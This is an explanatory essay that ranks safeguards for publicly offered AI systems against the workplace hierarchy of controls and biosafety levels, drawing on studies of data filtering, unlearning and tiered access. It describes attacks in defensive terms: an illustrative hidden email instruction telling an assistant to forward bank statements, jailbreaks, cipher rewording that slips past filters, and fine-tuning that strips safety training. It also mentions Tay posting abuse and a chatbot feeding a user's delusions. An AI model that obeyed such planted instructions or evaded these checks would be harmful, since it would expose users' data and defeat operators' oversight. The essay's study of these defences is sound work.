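# Access Limits and Input Filters for AI Systems Open to Untrusted Users

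## What are these controls, and how does workplace safety rank its own?

Companies offer chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (systems that act through other software, such as by sending mail or running code) to anyone who opens an account. Most of these users are untrusted, meaning only that the operator (the company running the service) has not checked who they are or what they want. Most want help with a letter or a spreadsheet. A few want help with fraud, a few want to see what they can make the system do, and some are in a state where long conversations with a chatbot may hurt them.

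Operators can limit who uses an AI system, what it can access and how much anyone can use it, or they can have software judge its inputs and outputs. Workplace safety professionals have long faced a similar choice between machine guards, rules and earplugs, and they rank their options in a fixed order called the hierarchy of controls. People who compare AI safeguards borrow that order, so the reasons behind it matter.

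### One request, from login to answer

Suppose an AI assistant can read a user's mail and send replies. The user logs in and asks it to summarise the morning's messages and answer the one from her landlord. Another message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white type on a white background for any AI system that reads it to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address.

An access barrier is a rule, applied at login, about who may use the system or some of its capabilities. The operator may require a password, an identity document or a place on an approved list. After login, a rate limit caps the number of requests an account may make in a given time. If the cap is fifty an hour, the fifty-first request in that hour gets no answer, whatever it contains. Some operators add an exposure limit, which caps the length of one conversation or a user's total time with the system.

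The next control is the input filter. It is a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort text, and it scores how likely a request is to be harmful. The operator picks the score above which the service blocks a request before it reaches the model. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. The request about the landlord passes easily. The stranger's hidden line is in mail the assistant has not fetched yet, so the filter will check it only if the operator also runs the filter on the material the assistant reads later.

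The request now reaches the model, which may refuse it because developers train models to decline certain requests. Attackers try to get around this training with adversarial inputs, which are text, images or files made to get an AI system to do what its operator forbids. A jailbreak is an adversarial input from the user that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so an attacker has to find it only once. The hidden line in the stranger's mail is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the system reads and then follows. Training may teach the model to ignore such instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

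Suppose the model obeys the line. It cannot send mail itself, so it writes a command to a mail program, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can enforce a permission limit, a rule about the data, tools and actions available to the AI system. If the rule lets the assistant write only to addresses in the user's contacts, the bank statements stay where they are, even if nobody has noticed the attack. The injection might still make the assistant do something the rule allows, such as sending the landlord an insulting reply. Last, an output filter scores the answer before the user sees it and blocks it if the score is too high.

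Real services order these steps differently, and many lack some of them. An agent on a long task may repeat the loop between the model and the permission limit dozens of times for a single request.

### Hard and soft

Access barriers, rate limits, exposure limits and permission limits are hard controls because fixed rules enforce them without judging what a message means. Filters and the model's own refusals are soft controls because they depend on judgments about content, which can be wrong.

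A hard control can still be weak. A thief with a stolen password can get through an access barrier, and a permission limit that lets an assistant write to anyone protects nothing. A hard control may also involve guesswork. For example, an identity check may use software that compares a face with a passport photograph and sometimes gets it wrong. But an attacker cannot change a hard control's result by rewording a request. Soft controls are all vulnerable to rewording. The input filter, the refusal and the output filter all work on the meaning of text, so a request in an unusual cipher might get past all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

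Safety scientists also use the words "hard" and "soft", but they define them differently. In *What is a safety 'control'?*, a systematic review of how their field uses such terms, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2026) report that "hard" defences are usually physical, such as barriers and alarms, while "soft" ones are regulations, procedures and training. One scheme in their review even counts protective clothing as hard. Findings about hard or soft controls in one field therefore need care when applied to the other.

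### Who harms whom

A user can use the system to harm other people. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write letters to two hundred pensioners. The victims never use the system and have no say in how it is set up.

A user can also corrupt the system itself. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and that talked like a young American. Within hours, users found that they could feed it abuse and get abuse back, partly through a function that repeated whatever they told it to repeat. Tay was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologised. Prompt injection also corrupts the system, but the attacker need not be a user.

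The system can also harm the person using it, for example by giving wrong advice about a medicine or by feeding a delusion over weeks of conversation. This user is not attacking anything and may well resent being protected.

The controls bear on these cases very unevenly.

| Control | Kind | A user harms others | Someone corrupts the system | The system harms its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access barrier | Hard | Keeps out people who fail the check | Misses strangers who plant text in mail or web pages | Can keep children out |
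| Rate limit | Hard | Caps the volume of misuse and the number of tries at a jailbreak | Slows a crowd like Tay's | Little effect on a slow conversation |
| Exposure limit | Hard | Little effect on short requests | Cuts off attacks that build up over many turns | Its main use |
| Input filter | Soft | Blocks requests it recognises | Catches some injections, if it also scans fetched material | Can pick up signs of distress |
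| Model's refusal | Soft | Declines requests it recognises | Is often the thing under attack | Can decline to give dangerous advice |
| Permission limit | Hard | Restricts what the system can do, though not what it can tell | Caps the damage after a successful attack | Little effect where the harm lies in words |
| Output filter | Soft | Can stop a harmful answer after a jailbreak | Can keep a corrupted system's abuse from the public | Can stop some dangerous advice |

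The ranking of controls comes from factories, where a hazard ordinarily hurts the people who work near it. Only the last column looks like that kind of problem.

### Five levels and a noisy press

The best-known version of the hierarchy is that of NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which is part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives five levels in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. To see what separates them, suppose that a metal-stamping press makes a noise of 100 dBA where its operator stands. (The unit is the decibel, weighted to match the sensitivity of the human ear.)

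Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The factory could redesign its product to need no stamped parts, then remove the press. It could also buy the parts ready-made, though that may only move the noise to another company's workers. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as a quieter press. CDC adds that the buyer should compare the new machine's risks with those of the old one.

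An engineering control leaves the press as loud as before but reduces the noise that reaches people. *Hierarchy of Controls Applied to Hearing Loss Control*, a guide to workplace noise, suggests an insulated enclosure for the machine, a barrier between machine and worker, or a booth for the worker. Administrative controls change how the work is organized. The factory might run the press when few people are around, or give the operator quieter tasks for part of the shift. The guide warns against administrative controls that expose more employees to noise. Job rotation can easily do that, since splitting one operator's eight-hour shift among four people exposes all four. Personal protective equipment, here earplugs or earmuffs, comes last and is for noise above 85 dBA that the other measures cannot bring down to a safe level.

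A limit on time near the press counts as an administrative control because CDC defines that level as work practices that reduce the duration, frequency or intensity of exposure. The machine is as dangerous as before, and the limit reduces the operator's exposure only if somebody tracks the time and the operator leaves when it runs out.

The dose can still be calculated exactly. The US noise rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) allows eight hours a day at 90 dBA, four at 95 and two at 100. These figures fit the formula T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5), where T is the permitted time in hours and L is the sound level, so every five extra decibels halve the time. An enclosure that makes the press ten decibels quieter therefore reduces the dose as much as cutting an eight-hour shift to two hours. The rule requires "feasible administrative or engineering controls", and protective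 equipment only where those fail, so it ranks protective equipment below the other two but does not rank engineering above administration. CDC's *Preventing Occupational Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* uses a stricter threshold than 90 dBA, recommending a protection programme until the noise is below 85.

If the factory fits a timer that cuts power to the press after two hours, the limit is the same, but nobody has to remember it. CDC lists among the features of an effective engineering control that users cannot modify it and need to do very little for it to work. A locked timer has both features. Whether a time limit is a weak control seems to depend more on who or what enforces it than on the fact that it limits time.

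Limits on access are similarly hard to rank, because two US agencies place much the same measure near opposite ends of the hierarchy. CDC lists "limiting access to hazardous areas or machinery" among the administrative controls. OSHA, the US workplace regulator, lists a similar rule under elimination. Its *Hierarchy of Controls Worksheet* uses the example of a forklift that struck a pedestrian in a warehouse, and the rule allows only people necessary to the operation to walk through.

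### Why the upper levels come first

CDC uses this order because the upper three levels control exposure without significant human interaction, while the lower two require continuous effort from workers and their supervisors. For example, the earmuffs protect the operator only when he wears them.

AIChE (2014), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, expresses the same idea as a difference between "can't" measures, which make the accident physically impossible, and "don't" measures, which tell people not to cause it. Written procedures and warning signs are "don't" measures, and so, less obviously, are many mechanical safety devices. The AIChE's example is the Glock pistol, which has its safety catch built into the trigger. Its owner must still keep everything away from the trigger, and in one reported case a jacket's drawstring reached it.

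*Rethinking the Hierarchy of Controls*, a trade article in Occupational Health and Safety, goes through the levels one at a time. It says that procedures fail when people are tired, distracted or unsupervised, that workers find ways around any procedure that slows production, and that protective equipment fails when someone wears it wrongly. The article describes a mail-sorting operation where employees kept cutting their hands on deep, sharp-edged boxes. The safety committee ordered cut-resistant gloves, but they made sorting clumsy and employees didn't always wear them. The firm then introduced a mechanical pusher that moved the items without anyone reaching into the boxes.

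The story is sensible, but it shows how loosely practitioners apply the levels. The article calls the pusher a substitution, an elimination of the hazard and proof that engineering controls work, all within a few lines. The pusher also works only if an employee picks it up. The article gives no injury figures from before or after the pusher was introduced.

The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, which applies the hierarchy to carcinogens at work, says that engineering controls generally depend less on individual compliance but still depend on proper implementation. For example, someone has to design an extractor fan, and someone has to clean its filter when it clogs. Moving up the hierarchy takes the burden off the worker at the machine and puts part of it on designers and maintenance staff, who also make mistakes but usually have more time to get things right.

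### What the ranking rests on

Raheemy and colleagues trace one of the earliest formal versions of the hierarchy of controls to the 1955 edition of the US National Safety Council's accident prevention manual, which had three steps: eliminate the hazard, guard it at its source, and protect the operator. They conclude that the modern version rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. They rely on a 2020 study by Ralph Barnett, who reviewed 66 publications since 1952, found 21 different versions of the hierarchy, and concluded that such rankings generally lack a scientific foundation. Elsewhere, Raheemy and colleagues refer to "more than 66 versions" rather than 66 publications, which suggests some caution about the count. Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, also note that the hierarchy has attracted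 little scientific interest, although safety institutes in at least four countries recommend it.

The official wording has also changed. An older NIOSH page, *Hierarchy of Controls*, explains the ranking by the idea that methods at the top are "potentially more effective and protective". CDC's current page omits "potentially" and states that the upper levels "are more effective".

Some studies have measured the effects of controls, though, and their results support the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison. It covers 100 studies of 120 interventions, including 16 randomised trials, 30 controlled before-and-after studies and 54 that followed a measure such as injuries over time. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, and they were most effective when they required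 no "decision-to-use", meaning that no worker or workplace had to choose to apply them. Training and coaching were less effective, and training alone had no real effect. Combinations of measures had moderate to strong effects, particularly when they included an engineering control. Dyreborg and colleagues consider these findings consistent with the hierarchy.

That is fair, but they tested coarser categories than the five levels. They grouped interventions by target (attitudes, behaviour, physical condition, safety culture, or the structure of the workplace) and counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls. So their results cannot show that elimination beats substitution, or that either beats a good guard. They call the evidence on administrative controls insufficient or limited. They covered accidents but not diseases caused by long exposure, and only about a third of the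 studies were of high quality. Their searches stopped in July 2015.

*Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a later survey by the research institute RAND Europe for Lloyd's Register Foundation, did not fill the gap. It examined 53 reviews published from 2015 onward and found the evidence sparse, mixed and often poor. Some studies measured what workers knew about safety but not whether fewer of them got hurt. Twelve of the reviews dealt with education and training, which are near the bottom of the ranking, and only four dealt with technology and engineering, which are near the top.

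Some results don't fit the order well. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain*, a review of ways to keep workers cool, found that changing the surroundings worked best, which fits the order. But clothing came second, even though it is protective equipment and should have come last. Many of the most effective methods were also too expensive to be practical for employers.

The sharpest professional criticism of this ranking comes from medicine. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) sorted 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams in four British hospitals by the NIOSH levels. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls, one was a substitution and none was an elimination. Liberati and colleagues suspect that this result reflects a problem with the ranking rather than with the hospitals.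 They note that "training" covers everything from a lecture to a full simulation of an emergency, and that a supposedly weak measure can work very well if it fits the hazard. If the hazard is that staff do not know a procedure, teaching them is the obvious remedy, and a machine guard would not help. The study did not measure whether the 35 administrative measures made patients safer, so it is a good argument against ranking measures by type alone but not evidence that the supposedly weak ones work.

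The hierarchy is mostly an argument about reliability. Empirical evidence supports its broadest claim, that measures that work whatever the worker decides tend to prevent more injuries than measures that depend on the worker. The finer order of the five steps is professional judgment. It may be right, but nobody seems to have tested it step by step.

Recent proposals to revise the hierarchy mostly add to it. In 2024 the American Industrial Hygiene Association published a white paper on the hierarchy. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, writes that it gives safety staff more models to choose from and helps them compare costs and combine measures, but keeps procedures and protective equipment at the bottom. Roberts (2024), in *New White Paper Discusses the Hierarchy of Controls*, reports that the variants include one for plants that handle extremely hazardous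 substances and one for workers' general well-being, and that all of them rank keeping a hazard out of the workplace above making changes later. Neither account mentions new measurements. Some American standards have added levels, such as "avoidance" above elimination, for hazards prevented at the design review, and "warnings" between engineering and administration.

*The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls*, an article in Occupational Health and Safety, proposes ranking the administrative controls among themselves, again by how much effort each demands of people. Warnings come first, then forms and checklists, then work practices such as job rotation and restricted access, then written procedures, and finally training. The article concedes that a well-designed administrative control will often work better than a poorly designed engineering one, which is close to the hospital researchers'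 point.

Raheemy and colleagues prefer to judge each control by its properties rather than its level. They find four that recur in the literature: a control targets a specific hazard, acts directly on the harmful energy, can be checked, and keeps working when people make mistakes. Construction researchers define a stricter category, the "direct control", which must remain effective despite unintentional human error. That definition doesn't cover deliberate misuse, which matters when the user may be an attacker. Raheemy and colleagues exclude AI from their review, noting only that AI controls act on information and decisions, whereas a machine guard acts on energy.

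## How has the workplace hierarchy been applied to AI, and what has to change?

Few people have applied the workplace hierarchy to AI. Workplace safety specialists have written about AI as a hazard to employees, and some AI researchers have borrowed a shorter ranking from product safety. No published work seems to sort the controls against untrusted users into all five levels of the hierarchy.

### Protecting workers from AI

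*You vs. the Robot Factory* (Sadowski, 2025) proposes a field called "algorithmic hygiene", modelled on industrial hygiene, the profession that measures and controls workplace hazards. NIOSH funded the article, but the views are Sadowski's own.

Sadowski imagines a chemical factory in which software drives the forklifts, runs the ventilation and sends workers their instructions by chatbot. He argues that software cannot create a new physical, chemical or biological hazard because it has no physical substance. Forklifts driven by people can also hit someone, but software changes how likely a collision is and which controls suit it. Sadowski calls this mediating a hazard. Software can, however, cause stress directly when it changes how people work together or which skills they need.

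Sadowski divides the controls by who can apply them. The factory can change the work, for example by teaching everyone near the forklift how it behaves, but only the developer can change the software, for example by adding explanations of the forklift's movements. The developer is usually another company, so the factory may have to ask it for changes. A shop that builds a help desk on another company's model is in the same position, because it can decide who logs in but usually cannot change how the model was trained.

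He also keeps elimination as an option. For a ventilation system that uses cameras and AI to shut off machinery when someone enters a restricted area, he asks whether a laser curtain or a door with a switch might be safer.

Sadowski based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and offers it as a starting point. It is meant to protect workers from AI, and attackers come up only briefly, as hackers who might steal data or alter what an algorithm does. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) summarises it alongside five options for managing AI risk, such as independent audits and certification. These five options are ways of checking a system and don't correspond to levels of the hierarchy.

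NIOSH has already had to reword the hierarchy's five levels for stress and similar hazards. The version in *An urgent call to address work-related psychosocial hazards and improve worker well-being* begins much like the original, with eliminating bad working conditions, substituting healthier policies and redesigning the work environment. The last two levels are now educating employees and encouraging healthy practices. Protective equipment is no longer included, presumably because none exists for a hazard like an unreasonable deadline. Users would likewise have no protective equipment against a chatbot that feeds their delusions.

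*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 216 sources on how AI may affect workers. Fewer than half proposed any controls, and almost none tested them. The review covers prompt injection as a danger to people who work near a robot that an intruder has taken over. But it sorts controls by hazard rather than ranking them by strength, and according to the review, there is no accepted measure of how secure an AI system is.

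### A shorter ranking from product safety

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) comes closest to a hierarchy for AI itself. It starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to product safety, which ranks inherently safe design above guards and protective devices, and those above information for users. The guide's reasoning resembles CDC's. A safe design tends to stay safe, but guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

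Ziosi and colleagues then arrange AI safeguards by where they act, starting with changes to the training data, then changes to the model, then filters and monitoring around it, and finally documentation and other help for the outside world. They call this an attempt, and some of their own evidence counts against it. Removing material from the training data seems to work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A hierarchy is meant to help people choose safeguards by their expected effectiveness, and they conclude that this may be hard to do in advance for AI.

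They find a similar problem with "unlearning", extra training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. This training suppresses the capability in most situations, but attackers can easily bring it back. A measure can therefore be fragile even if it acts deep inside the model.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes a different lesson from safety engineering, namely that a reliable component does not make a system safe. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions perfectly is reliable, but it would also follow a fraudster's instructions. The paper draws on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson and recommends looking for hazards in the whole system, including the institutions around it.

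The table matches the five workplace levels with controls on AI systems. Most of the matches are proposals, and the last column shows which matches a published source supports.

| Level | Counterpart for AI systems | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Not offering the system, or never teaching it the dangerous capability | Sadowski on unnecessary algorithms; Ziosi and colleagues liken data filtering to inherently safe design |
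| Substitution | Offering a less capable model | Proposal |
| Engineering controls | Permission limits | Proposal |
| Administrative controls | Access barriers, rate limits and exposure limits; rules of use | CDC's definition, though it was written for workplaces |
| Protective equipment | Warnings to users, and the caution of people who receive fraudulent messages | Proposal; a loose match |

### Elimination: knowledge the model never had

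Not offering an AI system eliminates both its hazards and its benefits. Developers can try to eliminate only dangerous knowledge by leaving it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on knowledge related to biological threats. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and alter.

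Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for suspicious terms and keeps any with fewer than two, about 92 per cent of the main training data. The second uses a classifier to separate the dangerous documents among the rest from ordinary biology. They estimate that filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training took. In the main phase of training, however, they removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier.

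O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. They then gave the models a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They saw no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

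Next they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the finished models, or training them further, on the kind of text they had removed. They used up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is extra training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. Its effect quickly wore off even when they fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

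This result is strong compared with the alternatives, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a well-funded attacker could run it for much longer. The models were also small compared with today's leading systems, and the test measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm.

Filtering training data leaves a larger gap, because a model can still use the missing information if it is supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well by reading the abstracts, even though they hadn't learned the material in training. A factory that stops using a solvent doesn't have to worry that workers will bring it back in, but a user could paste such text into a conversation, and an assistant with a search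 tool could fetch it.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtering closed this gap, but none of the researchers' defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the text could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single abstract, but less so when the model can explain and connect fifty papers.

They also suggest that a company could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Researchers with a good reason to use the knowledge could still get it, but the elimination would then depend on an access barrier.

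### Substitution: a weaker model for strangers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and is open to anyone anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development and requires registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 holds the most capable systems and is open only to vetted organisations, with full records of use. Giving strangers Tier 1 instead of Tier 3 is close to replacing a loud press with a quieter one, though the paper doesn't present its tiers as a hierarchy of controls.

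One scheme assigns each system a tier on four scales: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field where it works, and its purpose and safety record combined. The system's overall tier is the highest of the four, or T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). A tutoring program might be in Tier 1 on three of the scales, but its autonomy could put it in Tier 3 overall if it can also act on outside systems for long periods without supervision.

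For Tier 1 they recommend a small model or a distilled one (trained to imitate a larger model). They argue that it would provide most of the educational value with much less potential for misuse. They favor it because its limits are part of its design, so an attacker who removes its refusals does not gain a more capable model. Safety training is easier to undo than those limits, and they cite researchers who removed it from one large open-weight model for less than $200 of computing.

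The proposal is untested, but workplace experience suggests what to test. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* warns that a substitute for a carcinogen can have other health effects, or may be less strictly regulated only because it hasn't been studied enough. Likewise, a smaller model might give worse advice about a medicine or be easier to fool with a prompt injection. If so, the system would be safer against fraudsters and biological attackers but worse for its ordinary users.

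Attackers can also use other models. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so a capability that one company withholds from strangers may soon be free to download. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish powerful models anyway, and claim only that tiers would make uncontrolled copies rarer and more expensive.

### Sorting the lower levels

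Permission limits fit the engineering level of the hierarchy well. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points companies that deploy agents to established "deterministic, and infrastructure-level" controls. A deterministic control always gives the same result for the same action. One of the established controls is the sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching anything outside. Like an enclosure around a press, these controls leave the hazard unchanged and restrict what it can reach.

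Limits on access and use are harder to classify. Read literally, CDC's definition makes them all administrative controls. But a server can enforce a rate limit without anyone having to remember it, just as a locked timer enforces a time limit on the press, and CDC's reasoning would make such a rate limit an engineering control. A terms-of-service rule against fraud is administrative under both the definition and the reasoning.

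The lowest level, personal protective equipment, has hardly any counterpart in AI. Earmuffs protect the worker who wears them, and that worker normally wants them to work. But when a fraudster uses an AI system to write letters to pensioners, the pensioners may not know that AI was involved, and the system's operator has no way to equip them.

### Where does a filter belong?

Filters can reasonably be classed at the engineering level because they run automatically, users cannot switch them off, and they come between the model and the people it might hurt. Ziosi and colleagues place them in the system surrounding the model, which seems roughly the position of a guard in the product-safety ranking.

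Like filters, machine guards sometimes fail. A light curtain, which stops a press when a hand breaks the beam, might fail once in many thousand uses. The factory can plan for that rate because the operator isn't looking for the moment when the curtain fails.

An attacker looks for requests that a filter misses. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a thousand during testing. That rate is a fair guide as long as real requests resemble the test requests. If an attacker finds one wording that gets through and keeps using it, his requests no longer resemble the test requests, and the filter misses all of them.

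Filters also need continuous work. Ziosi and colleagues warn that monitoring can go out of date as models and users change, so the operator has to keep updating it. This makes filters look more like an administrative control than an engineering control such as an extractor fan. A fan needs maintenance too, but a filter also has to be updated because some users look for ways around it.

A filter's place in the hierarchy also depends on what happens after it finds something. In a blog post applying the five levels to software failures, Schwab, who has worked on several software teams, calls automated monitoring a mix of administrative control and protective equipment, because somebody still has to respond to the alert. CCOHS's *Hazard and Risk*, a Canadian guide, describes a national standard that, like some American ones, has a separate level for warnings. A classifier that only alerts a human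 reviewer would fit there, just below the engineering controls. One that blocks the request by itself belongs higher, at least when nobody is trying to evade it.

A filter's level in the hierarchy depends on who is using the system. It works much like a machine guard when an honest user comes across something dangerous by accident, but against an attacker it is closer to an earplug that someone other than the wearer can loosen.

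### Ranking controls by what an attacker can change

CDC ranks workplace controls largely by how much they require of the worker. When users are hostile, it may be better to rank controls by how much they depend on something the attacker can change. What he can change depends partly on whether he can only use a company's service or has the model on his own computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who releases a model's weights largely gives up the ability to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the release.

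The following order is a proposal, with the controls that seem hardest to get around at the top.

| Control | What an attacker must do if he only has the service | If he has downloaded the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability never taught | Supply the missing knowledge himself | He can also retrain the model on it |
| Permission limit | Do harm with the allowed actions, or break the software that enforces the limit | He can connect any tool he likes |
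| Access barrier | Get hold of someone else's login or documents | He needs no login |
| Rate limit | Use more accounts or take more time | No limit applies |
| Exposure limit | Start a new conversation or open a new account | No limit applies |
| Input and output filters | Find a wording that passes | He can leave them out |
| Model's refusal | Find a wording that works | He can train it away |

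The last two columns overlap somewhat. Some companies let customers fine-tune models that stay on the companies' own computers, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed GPT-4's safety training that way.

*Deep Ignorance* offers a small test of the idea. When attackers could only send prompts, circuit breaking did slightly better than data filtering on the multiple-choice questions, although filtering did better in the harder format. Once attackers could retrain the model, filtering did clearly better. The five-level hierarchy would put filtering first in both situations, because filtering removes the hazard at its source. Asking what attackers can change at least lets us predict that the comparison will shift when they get the weights.

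A public competition cited by Ziosi and colleagues also supports putting refusals near the bottom of the hierarchy. It collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. This total shows that working attacks are plentiful, but not how often an attempt works.

The rankings in the middle of the table are mostly guesswork. The price of a stolen identity may vary by country, and a rate limit is harder to avoid when the operator links accounts to verified phone numbers. The cost of defeating each control would be a better scale than a simple order because researchers can measure it, as with the $200 for removing safety training. Comparable figures for every control on the same system would do more to settle the ranking than further argument about levels.

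Even a good ranking of this kind would not show whether a control addresses a particular harm. Data filtering is at the top of the table, yet it does not seem to stop toxic language. A permission limit near the top does nothing about a fraudulent letter that the user copies out by hand. An operator has to ask first which harm a control prevents, and then how easily an attacker could get around it.

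The ranking also helps little when the system harms its own user. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often test controls on a model's behaviour in short exchanges, while some of the most severe harm builds up gradually. In such cases the user is usually not trying to defeat the controls, so CDC's original question about effort is more useful. A message suggesting a break works only if the user acts on it, whereas a conversation that closes automatically requires less effort from him, though he can still open another.

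## How do adversarial inputs differ from biological hazards?

Since the 1980s, microbiologists have used published safety levels to keep dangerous material away from people. AI developers have borrowed those levels, along with much of the vocabulary of infection.

Comparisons between AI risks and biological hazards take two forms. In one, the AI model is the microbe and its developer is the laboratory that must contain it. This helps a developer decide how much care a system needs. In the other, the hostile message is the microbe, the model is the patient, and an input filter is the mask. This is the comparison that applies to adversarial inputs, but it omits that someone wrote the message on purpose.

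### Four levels of containment

The fifth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2007), the standard US manual from CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes biosafety as the safe handling and containment of infectious microbes and other hazardous biological material. The manual, known as BMBL, first appeared in 1984. The current version, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes itself as advisory but notes that some people use it as a regulation. Its core principle is risk assessment, because no single document could list every combination of microbe and procedure.

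The assessment leads to one of four biosafety levels (BSLs), each of which adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical microbes | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless to healthy adults | Hand-washing and tidy work at an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Moderate risk, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, and a ventilated cabinet for work that may throw up droplets |
| BSL-3 | Potentially lethal and able to spread through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of doors, and air that flows inward |
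| BSL-4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets |

According to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, a laboratory should also use BSL-4 for close relatives of known BSL-4 microbes, and may move the work to a lower level only once it has enough data. The guide lists inhalation and contact with mucous membranes or broken skin as the ways these microbes reach staff.

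An AI operator could usefully list the routes by which hostile text can reach an assistant: the user's typing, uploaded files, web pages, emails and the output of other programs. Filtering only what the user types leaves the other four routes unprotected.

Laboratories also combine several barriers, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned its safeguards in a similar way in October 2024. It described four layers: rules about who gets which kind of access, classifiers that check requests and answers as they happen, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding to newly discovered jailbreaks. The biosafety manual has moved closer to workplace safety by putting more emphasis on the hierarchy of controls in its sixth edition than in its fifth, according to *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021),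 prepared by a committee of ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association.

### AI Safety Levels and what became of them

Some people have suggested that AI regulators adapt BMBL as a whole. Besides the biosafety levels, it contains profiles of known microbes and a risk assessment that laboratories repeat. Staff identify the dangers of the microbe and then those of the procedure, choose a level, consult an outside expert, check that everyone has the necessary skills, and keep reviewing the plan. Where data are scarce, they take stricter precautions.

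AI developers could follow most of these steps with few changes. The profiles would be harder to adapt, because a developer may replace an AI model within months, whereas a ten-year-old description of Marburg virus is still largely right.

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on biosafety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly pose no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as one that gives information about biological weapons too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

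A model could move down a level, as can happen in a laboratory. Anthropic allowed for this if defences against the danger improved elsewhere in society, but not merely because a competitor's model was just as dangerous.

The 2023 policy also named a weakness in the comparison. BSL-4 was written for viruses that exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. A BSL-3 laboratory keeps the public away from its cultures, whereas Anthropic lets the public use models that need ASL-3 protection and depends heavily on classifiers to stop people from getting dangerous help.

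The fixed levels lasted about two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) explained in February of that year that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. A microbiologist, by contrast, can study a virus for two years and still have the same virus, or nearly the same, at the end.

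The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only for the protections that existing models have. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and promises to maintain or improve them. It found a list of required controls too rigid for more capable models, so the policy instead describes the safety argument that a developer should be able to make.

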